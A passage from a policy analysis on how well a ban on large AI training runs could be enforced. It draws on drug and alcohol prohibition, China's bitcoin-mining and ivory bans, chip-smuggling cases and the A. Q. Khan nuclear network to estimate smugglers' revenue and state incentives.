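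This result depends on the starting price. By November 2026, smuggled servers cost about five times the US list price, so the hardware itself was already a small part of what buyers paid. If the second case started from that price, the money left after buying the hardware would fall by about 5 percent. In either case, smugglers would have to cover front companies, bribes and risk out of that money.

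The price is an input to the formula, so the formula does not show why it would rise. It may rise because the police can watch each smuggler more closely when there are fewer of them. Caulkins and Reuter measure the intensity of drug enforcement relative to the size of the market, not by the total number of arrests. If the same number of investigators pursued a fifth as many smugglers, each smuggler would face roughly five times as much attention and would want more money for the added risk.

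A shrinking market might also collapse. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that a drug market may need to reach a minimum size before buyers can easily find sellers. Heavy enforcement could in theory push a mass market below that size. But they give no example of this, and they think it is much easier to stop a mass market from forming. Drug enforcement has mostly pursued sellers, however, while a training ban would also remove many customers directly. The failure to shrink established drug markets is therefore weaker evidence about chips than it first seems.

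### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

Nobody has a good estimate of e for smuggled chips, and the estimates for drugs vary widely. Payne and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and took the median estimate for each drug in each study. The 44 medians averaged about 0.9, so a 10 percent price increase would reduce purchases by about 9 percent. The averages by drug were 0.79 for marijuana, 0.84 for cocaine, 0.94 for heroin and 1.08 for amphetamines.

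Becker and colleagues used a lower figure of about 0.5, though they said that no estimate was reliable. *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?* (Gallet, 2014) combined 462 estimates, which averaged 0.33. Payne and colleagues explain that about half of the studies in that analysis measured whether people used a drug at all, which usually responds less to price than the amount users buy. Both responses matter for smuggled chips, because a high price could make one company buy fewer servers and another buy none.

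The next table shows how much the choice of elasticity matters. Each entry is the largest share of demand that could remain without raising smugglers' revenue above today's level.

| Elasticity | Price × 5, no concealment cost | Price × 5, k = 5 | Price × 10, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 34% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 100% | 100% |

At an elasticity of 0.9, smugglers would earn less in both cases with a concealment cost, even if nobody lost the motive to buy. At 0.33, a ban would have to eliminate most of the demand to reduce their revenue.

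Even a good estimate for drugs would be a poor guide to a price increase this large. Most people who answer surveys or take part in experiments on drug prices have never seen the price rise fivefold. The estimates also differ between countries, averaging 0.79 for heroin in the United States and 1.92 in Australia. In one American study, purchases of methamphetamine rose with the price, probably because the drug had become purer.

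People may also misjudge how they would react. *Impact of khat price increases on consumption behavior* examined the use of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, in the Saudi region of Jazan after Saudi Arabia tightened its border with Yemen against khat smugglers. Users chewed less, but their average spending on khat nearly doubled, which suggests inelastic demand. When researchers asked the same population about further price increases of 10 to 50 percent, the answers implied elastic demand, with an elasticity of 2.38. Users may have reached the limit of what they could afford. But people can easily say on a questionnaire that they would cut back, so their actual spending is probably the better guide.

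A larger test came in 2006, when Colombia changed its drug policy to focus on seizing cocaine shipments and destroying laboratories. The country's cocaine supply fell from 522 tons to 200 tons by 2009, and the US street price rose from about $135 to $185 per pure gram, according to a research brief by Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that demand is inelastic and that the shortage increased traffickers' revenue.

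Those figures alone suggest the opposite. If supply fell by 62 percent and the price rose by 37 percent, buyers would have spent only about half as much. However, Peru and Bolivia also produce cocaine, so the total supply must have fallen by less, and prices in Mexico may have moved differently from those on American streets. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) claims more cautiously that seizures *can* increase traffickers' profits. The theory requires only that possibility, but we still don't know how often seizures have this effect.

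### Alcohol Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting liquor in the United States, but not drinking it or possessing it privately, according to the National Constitution Center. For about ten years, federal prosecutors did not charge anyone merely for buying a drink. When they tried, in *United States v. Farrar* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the buyer had committed no crime.

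An American drinker in the 1920s was therefore in much the same position as a Chinese company with smuggled servers today. The bootlegger took most of the legal risk, and the customer could drink at home. In the formula, a would be close to 1 and k close to 0, so revenue would rise with the price as long as e was below 1.

There are no official figures for alcohol consumption during Prohibition. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, which tend to rise and fall with drinking. They found that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. It stayed at about that level immediately after repeal.

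These statistics are imperfect substitutes for sales records. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease, can fall soon after people stop drinking because the liver partly recovers, but extra drinking may take years or decades to kill anyone. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strict the police are. If Miron and Zwiebel are roughly right, though, a ban may look more effective in its early years than it will be later. Bootleggers needed time to find suppliers and customers, and chip smugglers might also need time to adapt to a training ban.

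Later estimates of the effect are smaller. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills 2004) found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Miron's possible explanations include inelastic demand, a "forbidden fruit" effect that made alcohol more appealing, and prices that did not rise much because illegal sellers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations. The data give some support to the last of these.

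Americans may have spent more on alcohol during Prohibition while drinking less of it. Mark Thornton, a critic of Prohibition, writes in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* for the Cato Institute that annual spending was higher than before. He cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that the quantity purchased fell by about 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. After a 20 percent fall in quantity, any price rise above 25 percent would increase total spending. Incomes also rose in the 1920s, so Prohibition may not have caused all the extra spending.

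Prohibition is better evidence about export controls than about a training ban. It suggests that pressure on sellers can reduce sales without reducing total revenue, but we can learn little from it about what happens when buyers also have to hide. A ban on large training runs would resemble Prohibition if governments punished smugglers but never looked for illegal clusters.

The Supreme Court suggested that legislators had left buyers unpunished because they probably thought it more important for buyers to testify freely against sellers. A training ban that punished both buyers and sellers would give them a shared interest in silence. Prosecutors could offer leniency to buyers who named their suppliers, but a buyer with a working cluster would usually have to give it up to accept.

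### How chips differ from drugs and alcohol

Chips last for years, so their owners don't have to keep buying them the way cocaine users have to keep buying cocaine. The formula compares annual sales before and after a ban, and at first sales would probably fall more sharply than the number of chips people wanted to own. Suppose companies have 600,000 smuggled chips and replace a fifth of them, or 120,000, each year. If a ban halved the number they wanted to own, they would have 300,000 too many and could go two and a half years without buying any. Some would try to sell their surplus, which would lower prices and let hidden clusters buy chips that didn't have to cross a border. Smugglers' revenue might therefore drop almost to zero and recover later, when the remaining buyers began to need replacements.

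Because chips are durable, buyers can postpone an upgrade, which could also make them more sensitive to price in the short run than in the long run. A fall in chip sales right after a price increase would therefore be poor evidence that buyers had permanently lost interest. For addictive drugs, Becker and colleagues expect buyers to be less sensitive to price in the short run, since people need time to break a habit.

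The formula also assumes that demand falls smoothly as the price rises, which is a problem when purchases are large. A drug user can respond to a higher price by taking a little less, but a developer needs enough chips to finish a training run in a reasonable time. Suppose a run needs 390 chips and would be worth $50 million to its owner. The owner would buy all 390 at a full price of up to about $128,000 per chip, and none above that. Across hundreds of buyers, these all-or-nothing decisions would average out to something like the smooth response in the formula, but with only a handful of buyers, one decision could change the size of the whole market.

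Hidden buyers might also need more chips for the same work. The formula leaves this out because k covers only costs other than the chips. If each run needs three times as many chips, in line with Rahman's estimate, it costs three times as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers then attempt only 58 percent as many runs but still buy about 1.7 times as many chips in total. In the second case, this would raise smugglers' revenue from 79 to 137 percent of today's.

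Chip supply is much easier to restrict than drug supply. When governments suppress coca growing in one country, Caulkins and Reuter note, farmers and criminals elsewhere replace the lost supply. Smugglers have no similar replacement for Nvidia. If makers and inspectors tracked every new chip, smugglers would have to rely mostly on old ones, and higher prices would do little to increase supply.

If supply is limited, the cost of hiding servers would reduce the price smugglers could charge. Suppose smugglers can get only 500 servers, and buyers will take all 500 at a full price of $1 million each, including the cost of hiding them. If hiding a server costs nothing, smugglers can charge the full $1 million. If it costs $400,000, they can charge only $600,000, and their revenue falls from $500 million to $300 million on the same number of sales. In such a market, a high k would lower m, whereas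 the cases above treat the two as independent.

A tight supply might also leave fewer dealers. Competing dealers cannot raise prices much on their own, but a single dealer could earn more from fewer sales by raising prices while buyers responded weakly. He would stop only once the elasticity of demand was above 1. Becker and colleagues point out that drug demand, with an elasticity of about 0.5, does not fit a market with one seller. The similar prices in the three large chip deals of 2024 and 2025 also suggest competition. A ban that drove out most smugglers but left one well-connected group could increase that group's revenue considerably. Further pressure that raised the group's costs would then tend to reduce its revenue.

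## What did China's bans on bitcoin mining and ivory do to demand?

Two recent Chinese bans put more pressure on users than governments' efforts against drugs and alcohol, which have mostly targeted sellers. China closed its legal market for elephant ivory at the end of 2017 and banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The mining ban is the closer precedent for a training ban because mining also needs expensive specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and because the ban stopped people from running machines they had bought lawfully.

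### The 2021 mining ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose network pays new coins to miners, the people who help run it. Miners use computers to guess the answer to a puzzle, and those who make more guesses per second win more often. Guessing speed is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one EH/s is a quintillion guesses per second. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines are running, so miners compete for shares of a roughly fixed reward.

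China's share of the world's bitcoin mining power was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In June 2021 the authorities ordered state-owned power grids to stop supplying mines, and the two main mining regions, Xinjiang and Sichuan, went offline, according to The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders*. The world's mining power fell by 38 percent that month, roughly China's share before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021).

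The Cambridge data showed no mining in China for two months, and then mining seemed to return all at once. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts China's share of the world total at 22.3 percent in September 2021. The Cambridge series ends in January 2022, but the mining company Luxor publishes newer estimates, including Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), which covers the third quarter of 2026. The May 2021 figures below are Cambridge's, as quoted in DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021).

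| Date | China's share | China's mining power | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | | Cambridge |
| May 2021 | 44% | 70.9 EH/s | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

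Seven months after the ban, China had a little over half as much mining power as in May 2021. Its mining power has since grown well beyond the pre-ban level, mainly because machines became faster. If mining in China had grown as quickly as it did elsewhere, the country would have had about 650 EH/s in mid-2026 instead of 115. That comparison exaggerates the ban's effect, because China's share was already shrinking and the machines that left China added to growth elsewhere.

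Other analysts think more mining survived. CryptoQuant, a data firm, estimated in November 2025 that 15 to 20 percent of the world's mining capacity was in China, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

### Counting miners who hide

Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each miner who connects to it, and the address usually indicates a country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools, with between 32 and 38 percent of the world's mining power, gave Cambridge country totals based on these addresses. Cambridge then assumed that the rest of the network was spread across countries in the same proportions.

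Miners can disguise their addresses with a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay, which can make a machine in Sichuan appear to be in Germany. In the Cambridge data for August 2021, Germany and Ireland together accounted for about 9 percent of the world's hashrate, or 11 EH/s, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country.

The fall in Chinese mining in June 2021 was real, because the world total fell too, and a VPN can't change that total. The figure of zero for July and August was probably wrong. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) questioned how a fifth of the world's mining could reappear so suddenly, and Cambridge agreed that nobody could find or build that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge thinks many Chinese miners kept going, or soon restarted, behind foreign relays, and switched to Chinese relays as they became more confident.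 Chinese relays are faster for them, and a miner whose answer arrives late can lose the reward.

Someone who relied on the data in August 2021 would have concluded that mining in China had ended, when a substantial part of it may have been running under foreign addresses. Any miners who kept their foreign relays after September are missing from the later figures too. Hashrate Index depends less on internet addresses. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a weighted mix of data from pools, trade in mining machines and the software that runs on them.

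Illegal training would be even harder to count than illegal mining, because miners have to connect to the bitcoin network to get paid, while a cluster in one building can train a model without an outside connection.

### What happened to used machines

Mining machines lost about half their value in the spring of 2021. A popular model, the Antminer S19, sold for an average of $11,451 in April and $6,673 in June, according to Hashrate Index's *Quarter 3 Report* (2021). Global Times' *Crypto mining machine prices plunge amid mine closures* (2021) reported that one seller in China said he would take any price, and that a related model that had cost more than 70,000 yuan was selling for about 30,000.

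Bitcoin also lost about half its value that spring, which would have made the machines cheaper even without a ban. Comparing regions can separate the two causes, because bitcoin has the same price everywhere. *Bitcoin ASIC Prices Hit Hard In Response to China Ban* (Harper) compares hundreds of advertised prices from mid-2021 with those of a month earlier. The S19 Pro was a recent machine and the S9 an old one.

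| Region | S19 Pro | Change in a month | S9 | Change in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $6,052 | −44% | $228 | −40% |
| North America | $7,037 | −38% | $324 | −38% |
| Former Soviet states | $9,611 | −12% | $408 | −18% |

If the 12 percent fall in the former Soviet states was all due to bitcoin, then the ban presumably lowered the price of the S19 Pro in China by another 36 percent. Compared with North America, the extra fall in China was only about 10 percent. The North American comparison probably understates the ban's effect, because machines from China were flooding that market as well. The comparison with the former Soviet states may overstate it, since Harper suspects that fewer machines were sold there, and advertised prices can be slow to adjust when sales are low.

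A shortage of places to plug in mining machines also pushed down their price. Harper notes that machines already running in a mining farm were worth more than idle ones, and that some owners sold because they couldn't find space. Under the MIRI draft, if owners had to move their AI chips into registered facilities within 120 days and there weren't enough facilities, chip prices could likewise fall further than demand for computing had, then recover as more facilities opened.

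Prices for mining machines recovered quickly. The S19 was back above $10,000 by September, and *2021 Year-End Report* (Harper and Vera, 2022) found that prices had almost fully recovered by the end of the year and that the gap between China and North America had narrowed. Bitcoin's own recovery helped, and so did the ban. When the Chinese machines shut down, the network automatically made its puzzle 28 percent easier, and each remaining machine earned about a third more bitcoin. Every miner who obeyed the ban therefore increased the income of those who didn't. Similarly, a lawful rival who stopped training would make an illegal model more valuable.

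The chips in a bitcoin machine can only mine, so an owner who is not allowed to mine has to sell the machine abroad, hide it or scrap it. Graphics cards, which were used to mine other digital currencies, are more like AI chips because they have other uses. Chinese miners were dumping them too, according to The Block's *Chinese crypto miners are dumping GPUs on secondhand trading site*, but gamers could still use them. If inference stayed legal, it would support the price of AI chips in the same way.

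### The machines that moved abroad

Much of the world's mining continued in other countries. Between April and August 2021, the US share of global hashrate rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent. By December, global hashrate was slightly above 190 EH/s, nearly back to its peak before the ban. Some of the recovery came from Chinese machines in new locations, but in Hashrate Index's view, more of it came from new machines switched on by North American companies. The ban greatly reduced demand for mining machines in China, at least for a while, but may hardly have reduced it worldwide.

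A worldwide training ban would aim to close this outlet. Without such an outlet, more owners might have quit mining, but mining in secret would also have been cheaper. A secret miner in Sichuan in late 2021 had to compete for machines with companies in Texas, which pushed the price back up. If mining had been illegal everywhere, used machines would probably have stayed very cheap, and anyone willing to take the risk could have bought many of them.

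### How miners hid, and how hard China looked

Cambridge found that underground miners mostly used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Some small farms in Sichuan bought power directly from hydroelectric plants, a long-standing grey area that an order to the state grid didn't cover. At least two owners still used Xianyu, a second-hand trading site, to advertise space for other people's machines during the crackdown. One asked 0.37 yuan (about 6 cents) per kilowatt-hour and said the power was available as long as the advertisement was up.

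Bitcoin mining later seems to have moved towards Xinjiang, a huge and thinly populated region with more electricity than it can export. A miner there told Reuters in 2025 that new projects were under construction. Other sources told Reuters that some indebted local governments had built too many data centers, leaving a surplus of power and computing capacity. Officials in such places would have had little reason to scrutinize a customer who paid for power that nobody else wanted.

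Until 2026 China also let manufacturers sell mining machines at home, which suggests that the government was not determined to stop mining. Canaan, the world's second-largest maker, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan did not confirm that figure, but it attributed its growing sales in China partly to that year's uncertainty over US tariffs and to a higher bitcoin price. It also said that China permitted companies to develop, make and sell the machines.

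China did enforce its mining ban to some extent. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) mentions rumors that police in Xinjiang had raided several farms and seized hundreds of thousands of machines, though it could not confirm them. In February 2026, eight government departments issued a stricter notice, which Conventus Law's *China* (2026) says the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved. The notice ordered existing mining projects to shut down and, according to Tiger Brokers' *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations*, banned manufacturers from selling mining machines in China.

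The new notice had little visible effect in its first months. ForkLog (2026) reported that China's share of global mining was 11.7 percent in the first-quarter estimate for 2026 and 12 percent in the second. Philpot's third-quarter figure, based on June data, is 12.2 percent. China's computing power fell about 8 percent over this period while the world's fell 12 percent, mainly because a low bitcoin price had made older machines unprofitable. But Philpot thinks enforcement in Xinjiang is reducing underground mining. Machine sales may also have gone underground, in which case an estimate based partly on machine trading would miss some of them.

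Mid-range mining machines in 2021 used 38 to 68 joules per trillion guesses, so the 40 EH/s in China in January 2022 would have drawn between 1.5 and 2.7 gigawatts, as much as several thousand clusters of 390 H100s. Satellites and power records are supposed to be most useful for finding large sites, but these miners used many small ones, and some local officials may not have wanted to find them.

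### Is hidden training like hidden mining?

Bitcoin mining is much easier to hide than AI training because ten machines in ten sheds earn as much as ten in one building. The chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, and Rahman estimates that spreading a large run across many sites would triple the hardware cost.

A miner also earns money throughout the operation. At the low point in the summer of 2021, recent machines cost about $62 per trillion guesses per second. At the end of September, that much computing power earned 29 cents a day, or about 24 cents after electricity at the Sichuan price, so the buyer would have recovered his money in less than nine months. If the police had a 5 percent chance of finding him each month, he could expect to complete 19 months before they did and, if earnings held steady, to make more than twice what he had paid. At the same risk, the hidden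 training run in the earlier example had to be worth nearly eight times what it would cost to do openly, because the owner got nothing unless he finished.

Illegally mined bitcoin is also easier to sell than access to an illegally trained model. A bitcoin from an illegal farm is worth as much as any other, and the buyer doesn't need to know who mined it, but a company selling access to a surprisingly good model would have to explain where it came from. So a similar ban on AI training would probably leave less illegal training by commercial chip buyers than the survival of mining in China suggests.

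The comparison with bitcoin mining is less reassuring about strategic buyers. Hidden mining only earns its owner money, and when the bitcoin price fell by half, many miners around the world switched off their machines without police action. A government that thought a secret model would give it a military advantage would not respond to prices the same way.

Governments may also exempt themselves. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate of its mining power rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the latest quarter. The state runs most of the machines, and the police go after private miners who draw electricity from the residential grid.

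China's mining ban was also a fairly weak test of enforcement, because Beijing wanted to save energy and protect financial stability, and a few secret farms didn't much threaten either. A government that believed illegal training could lead to human extinction would presumably search harder, pay informants and punish local officials who looked away. But the mining ban suggests that even in a country with a powerful police force, a national law can fail locally when the people who control the electricity profit from breaking it.

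### The ivory ban

China's ivory ban ended a legal market in a luxury good. The government promised to close more than a third of the country's licensed ivory workshops and shops by March 31, 2017 and the rest by the end of that year, according to *New study finds China’s ivory market shrinking* (2017) by TRAFFIC, an organization that monitors wildlife trade.

The largest known fall in ivory prices came before any of China's legal ivory businesses had to close. Save the Elephants' *Dramatic Changes in China's Ivory Trade* (2017) gives the average wholesale price of tusks as $2,100 per kilogram in early 2014, $1,100 in late 2015 and $730 in February 2017. Over these years the government made increasingly firm commitments to end the trade, and a dealer who expects a ban will pay less for stock he may not be able to sell. But WGBH's *Good news for elephants* (2017) lists other causes, including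 a slower economy and an anti-corruption campaign that made business people wary of giving ivory as a favor.

Prices kept falling as the deadline approached. A later briefing by TRAFFIC found that raw ivory was 17 to 38 percent cheaper at the end of 2017 than in the first half of the year, and that bracelets in 2018 were 9 percent cheaper. Dealers clearing their stock could explain some of the drop, but that alone should have raised sales. TRAFFIC counted an average of 274 new online advertisements a month in 2017, 61 percent fewer than in 2016. Some sellers may have moved to private chat groups, but lower prices and fewer offers suggest that demand fell.

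Consumer surveys also suggest that demand for ivory fell. The conservation group WWF and the research firm GlobeScan surveyed 2,000 people in 15 Chinese cities each year from 2017 to 2020. According to WWF's *Driving down demand for ivory in China*, 43 percent said before the ban that they intended to buy ivory at some point, but only 18 percent said so after interviewers reminded them that it would become illegal. In 2020, the figures were 19 percent before the reminder and 8 percent after it.

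In both years the reminder reduced the number of intending buyers by 58 percent. The survey questioned the same people before and after the reminder, a few minutes apart, so a weak economy or a change in fashion can't explain the difference. But people may not want to tell an interviewer that they plan to break the law, and surveys about intentions poorly predicted what khat users spent. The share who admitted buying ivory in the previous year fell to its lowest level in the survey series in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people away from shops and foreign markets.

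It is unclear how many sales moved to neighboring countries. Chinese travelers could still buy ivory in places such as Laos and Vietnam, and small items such as bracelets were easy to carry home. Dialogue Earth's *China's ivory ban sparks dramatic drop in prices across Asia* describes a trader who sold ivory in Hong Kong for $400 per kilogram, three years after turning down $650 from a Guangzhou factory. If Chinese buyers had simply bought as much ivory elsewhere, prices in other Asian markets should have held up better. However, this was in 2017, before the last Chinese shops closed, and low wholesale prices could have helped shops across the border expand later.

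People often buy ivory to display or give away, so a law that makes it embarrassing or dangerous to show removes much of the reason to own it. AI chips are similar in that most commercial buyers need to show customers and investors what they have. But unlike AI chips, an illegal ivory bracelet costs nothing to keep hidden in a drawer.

A ban on large AI training would also have to be more effective than a ban on ivory. Poachers would probably kill far fewer elephants if demand for ivory fell by 80 percent, but even if illegal training fell by that much, one of the remaining developers could still produce a dangerous model.

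## Would organized crime and states enter the market?

If a training ban drove most companies out of the market for smuggled chips, criminal groups and governments might take their place. Criminal groups would mostly sell chips for money and governments would mostly buy them for power, so enforcement that deterred one might not deter the other.

### What attracts organized crime

Organized crime here means groups that live off crime, usually several kinds, and protect their business with bribes and threats. They tend to prefer trades with high margins, regular customers, goods that are easy to move and officials they can corrupt.

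The margins on smuggled chips are already high enough to attract organized crime. In November 2026, a smuggled server with eight B300s cost about $2.8 million in China, roughly $2.25 million more than in the United States. If it weighed 150 kilograms, the markup was about $15,000 per kilogram, slightly more than the $13,500 by which the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose on its way to Miami. But a chip smuggler has to spend about $550,000 to buy the server, and he loses that money if customs officers find it.

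Repeat customers would be harder to find, because chips last for years. Selling spare parts to a hidden cluster would be a much smaller business than supplying the cluster originally. With only a few customers, a seller would also suffer badly if one of them was caught and named him.

Servers are fairly easy to move, since a van can carry several, but they are difficult to sell because they have serial numbers and few people have any use for them. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reported that the authorities had recovered $1 million of stolen data center equipment and $300,000 of copper wire at a truck stop near Chicago. Morales thinks the specialized equipment is probably hard to sell, whereas any crooked scrap dealer can take copper.

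Chip smugglers seem to have relied more on corrupt company insiders than on corrupt government officials. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) describes the Taiwanese case involving Nvidia and Supermicro employees in more detail. Prosecutors say the nine defendants sent 74 servers with B300 chips to China and faked a data center audit. The authorities seized another 56 servers at the border. Breaking US export rules is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to use other charges, such as breach of trust. Under the MIRI draft, the most useful insiders for smugglers would probably be the people who count chips in registered facilities.

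### Who smuggles and steals chips today

Most of the known smugglers are businesspeople. In October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in Southern California. They accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using documents that named acceptable customers (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid his firm over $176 million in ten months.

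Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven defendants in four US cases filed over the past year. They used methods much like those in the Supermicro case, and one of the front companies was a Tampa real estate business. These are accounts of traders and fraudsters, not of mafias or drug cartels. Established crime groups could still be involved in export smuggling in ways that investigators haven't discovered or made public. For example, they could launder the proceeds, and one of the charges against Lui is conspiracy to launder money.

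There is better evidence that organized criminals steal AI hardware. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, describes such theft as a $150 million problem for the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses in the hundreds of millions and reports that thieves hack accounts, fake GPS signals and send the hardware to China. If that is right, professional thieves already supply the Chinese black market, but probably only a small part of it, since Chinese dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025 alone.

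### How a ban could help criminal groups

Chip smugglers today mainly need to pass as honest customers. Faisal points out that in each of the four US cases, someone bought the chips legally from an American supplier before diverting them. Diverting chips this way would be much harder under the MIRI draft, because the treaty's technical body would track new chips. Smugglers would have to steal chips, bribe someone to report working ones as broken, or find old ones missing from the records. Criminal groups have more experience with theft and bribery than electronics traders do.

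Criminal groups can also enforce deals that nobody could take to court. A group with a reputation for violence could guarantee that the buyer paid and the seller delivered, in exchange for a share of the price.

Criminal groups would have few customers for AI chips. American bootleggers had millions of customers during Prohibition, whereas a training ban might leave a few dozen people who wanted a large hidden cluster. A gang that already robs trucks would have good reason to steal a truckload of servers, but much less reason to make chips its main business. The most likely result seems to be more theft and some work as middlemen, rather than a chip cartel.

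### Why governments would be harder to deter

The owner of a private cluster has to hide from the police, but a government can order its police to stay away. It could put a cluster on a military base with its own power supply, staff it with people who already work in secret, and bring in the chips on military aircraft that no customs officer would search. It could also keep all the chips in one place and so avoid most of the extra hardware that a scattered training run needs.

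Suppose a government wants to match the largest training runs of 2025, using $800 million of smuggled chips for a year. It spends $5 million a month on secrecy, has a 1 percent chance of discovery each month, and expects discovery to bring sanctions or an attack that would cost it $5 billion. The formula for the value of a hidden run implies that the run would be worth attempting if the result was worth about $1.6 billion, compared with $4.5 billion for the private developer in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but governments have considered paying more than $1.6 billion for a weapon. In 1991, Iranian officials offered Pakistan around $8 billion for access to its nuclear technology, according to a former Pakistani minister quoted by Time.

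For private buyers, a higher chance of being caught mattered much more than a larger penalty, but for the government in this example, the two matter about equally. Doubling the monthly risk to 2 percent would raise the necessary value to $2.5 billion, and doubling the penalty to $10 billion would raise it to $2.3 billion. Credible threats of sanctions or attack could therefore deter governments more than longer prison sentences would deter companies.

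Discovering a secret state project would depend on foreign spies and on people who left the project. Whistleblowers could not safely report it to their own police. The MIRI draft would require members to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues think some people who work on such projects may be afraid of superintelligence.

The draft would also let military data centers have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. This would give armies less reason to hide their lawful work. But other members might suspect that armies were hiding something at these sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the different rules could seem unfair.

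### The enforcement steps in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of cheating would start by filing a complaint. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could then order an inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also gather its own intelligence on the other.

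If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft also lists asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, members could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize the chips, or use military force to destroy them.

Scher and colleagues want force to be a last resort, but members could skip the earlier steps in an emergency. A single member could attack without the council's permission, and the council would review the decision afterwards. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack.

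Members could use the same measures against countries outside the treaty. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if they later had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

Other countries have already taken most of these steps against Iran's nuclear program. The Security Council imposed sanctions, the United States and Israel reportedly created a cyberweapon called Stuxnet that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

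It would be even harder to threaten China or the United States, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues mention two technical alternatives to threats. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or new chips could have locks that required regular approval from several countries. A smuggled chip with such a lock would become useless when the approval ran out, unless the buyer could disable the lock. Older chips without locks would therefore become more valuable to smugglers.

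### What the A. Q. Khan network sold

The nuclear black market is probably the best precedent for an illegal trade whose customers are mostly governments. Its best-known seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a firm that helped develop centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. This process, called enrichment, produces fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material that can be used in a bomb.

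*The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) explains that Khan probably took centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers home to Pakistan, where he was put in charge of building an enrichment plant. In the mid-1980s he began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. According to *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein), his first major foreign customer seems to have been Iran, in 1987. The table combines the two accounts.

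| Country | What Khan's network supplied or offered | Known price |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge assistance from 1987, and about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s | $3 million for one shipment |
| Libya | A bomb design, uranium gas and part of an order for 10,000 centrifuges | About $100 million in total |
| North Korea | Probably centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and a list of suppliers | Unknown |
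| Iraq | An offer of help with centrifuges and bomb design in 1990, from which Iraq said it received nothing | No known sale |
| Egypt | An offer that Egypt is thought to have refused | No known sale |
| Syria | An offer that reportedly led to nothing | No known sale |

A black market can evidently be extremely dangerous without being very large. Libya's centrifuges could have made enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* puts the value of Libya's purchases at $100 million over ten years. By comparison, one Chinese chip dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025.

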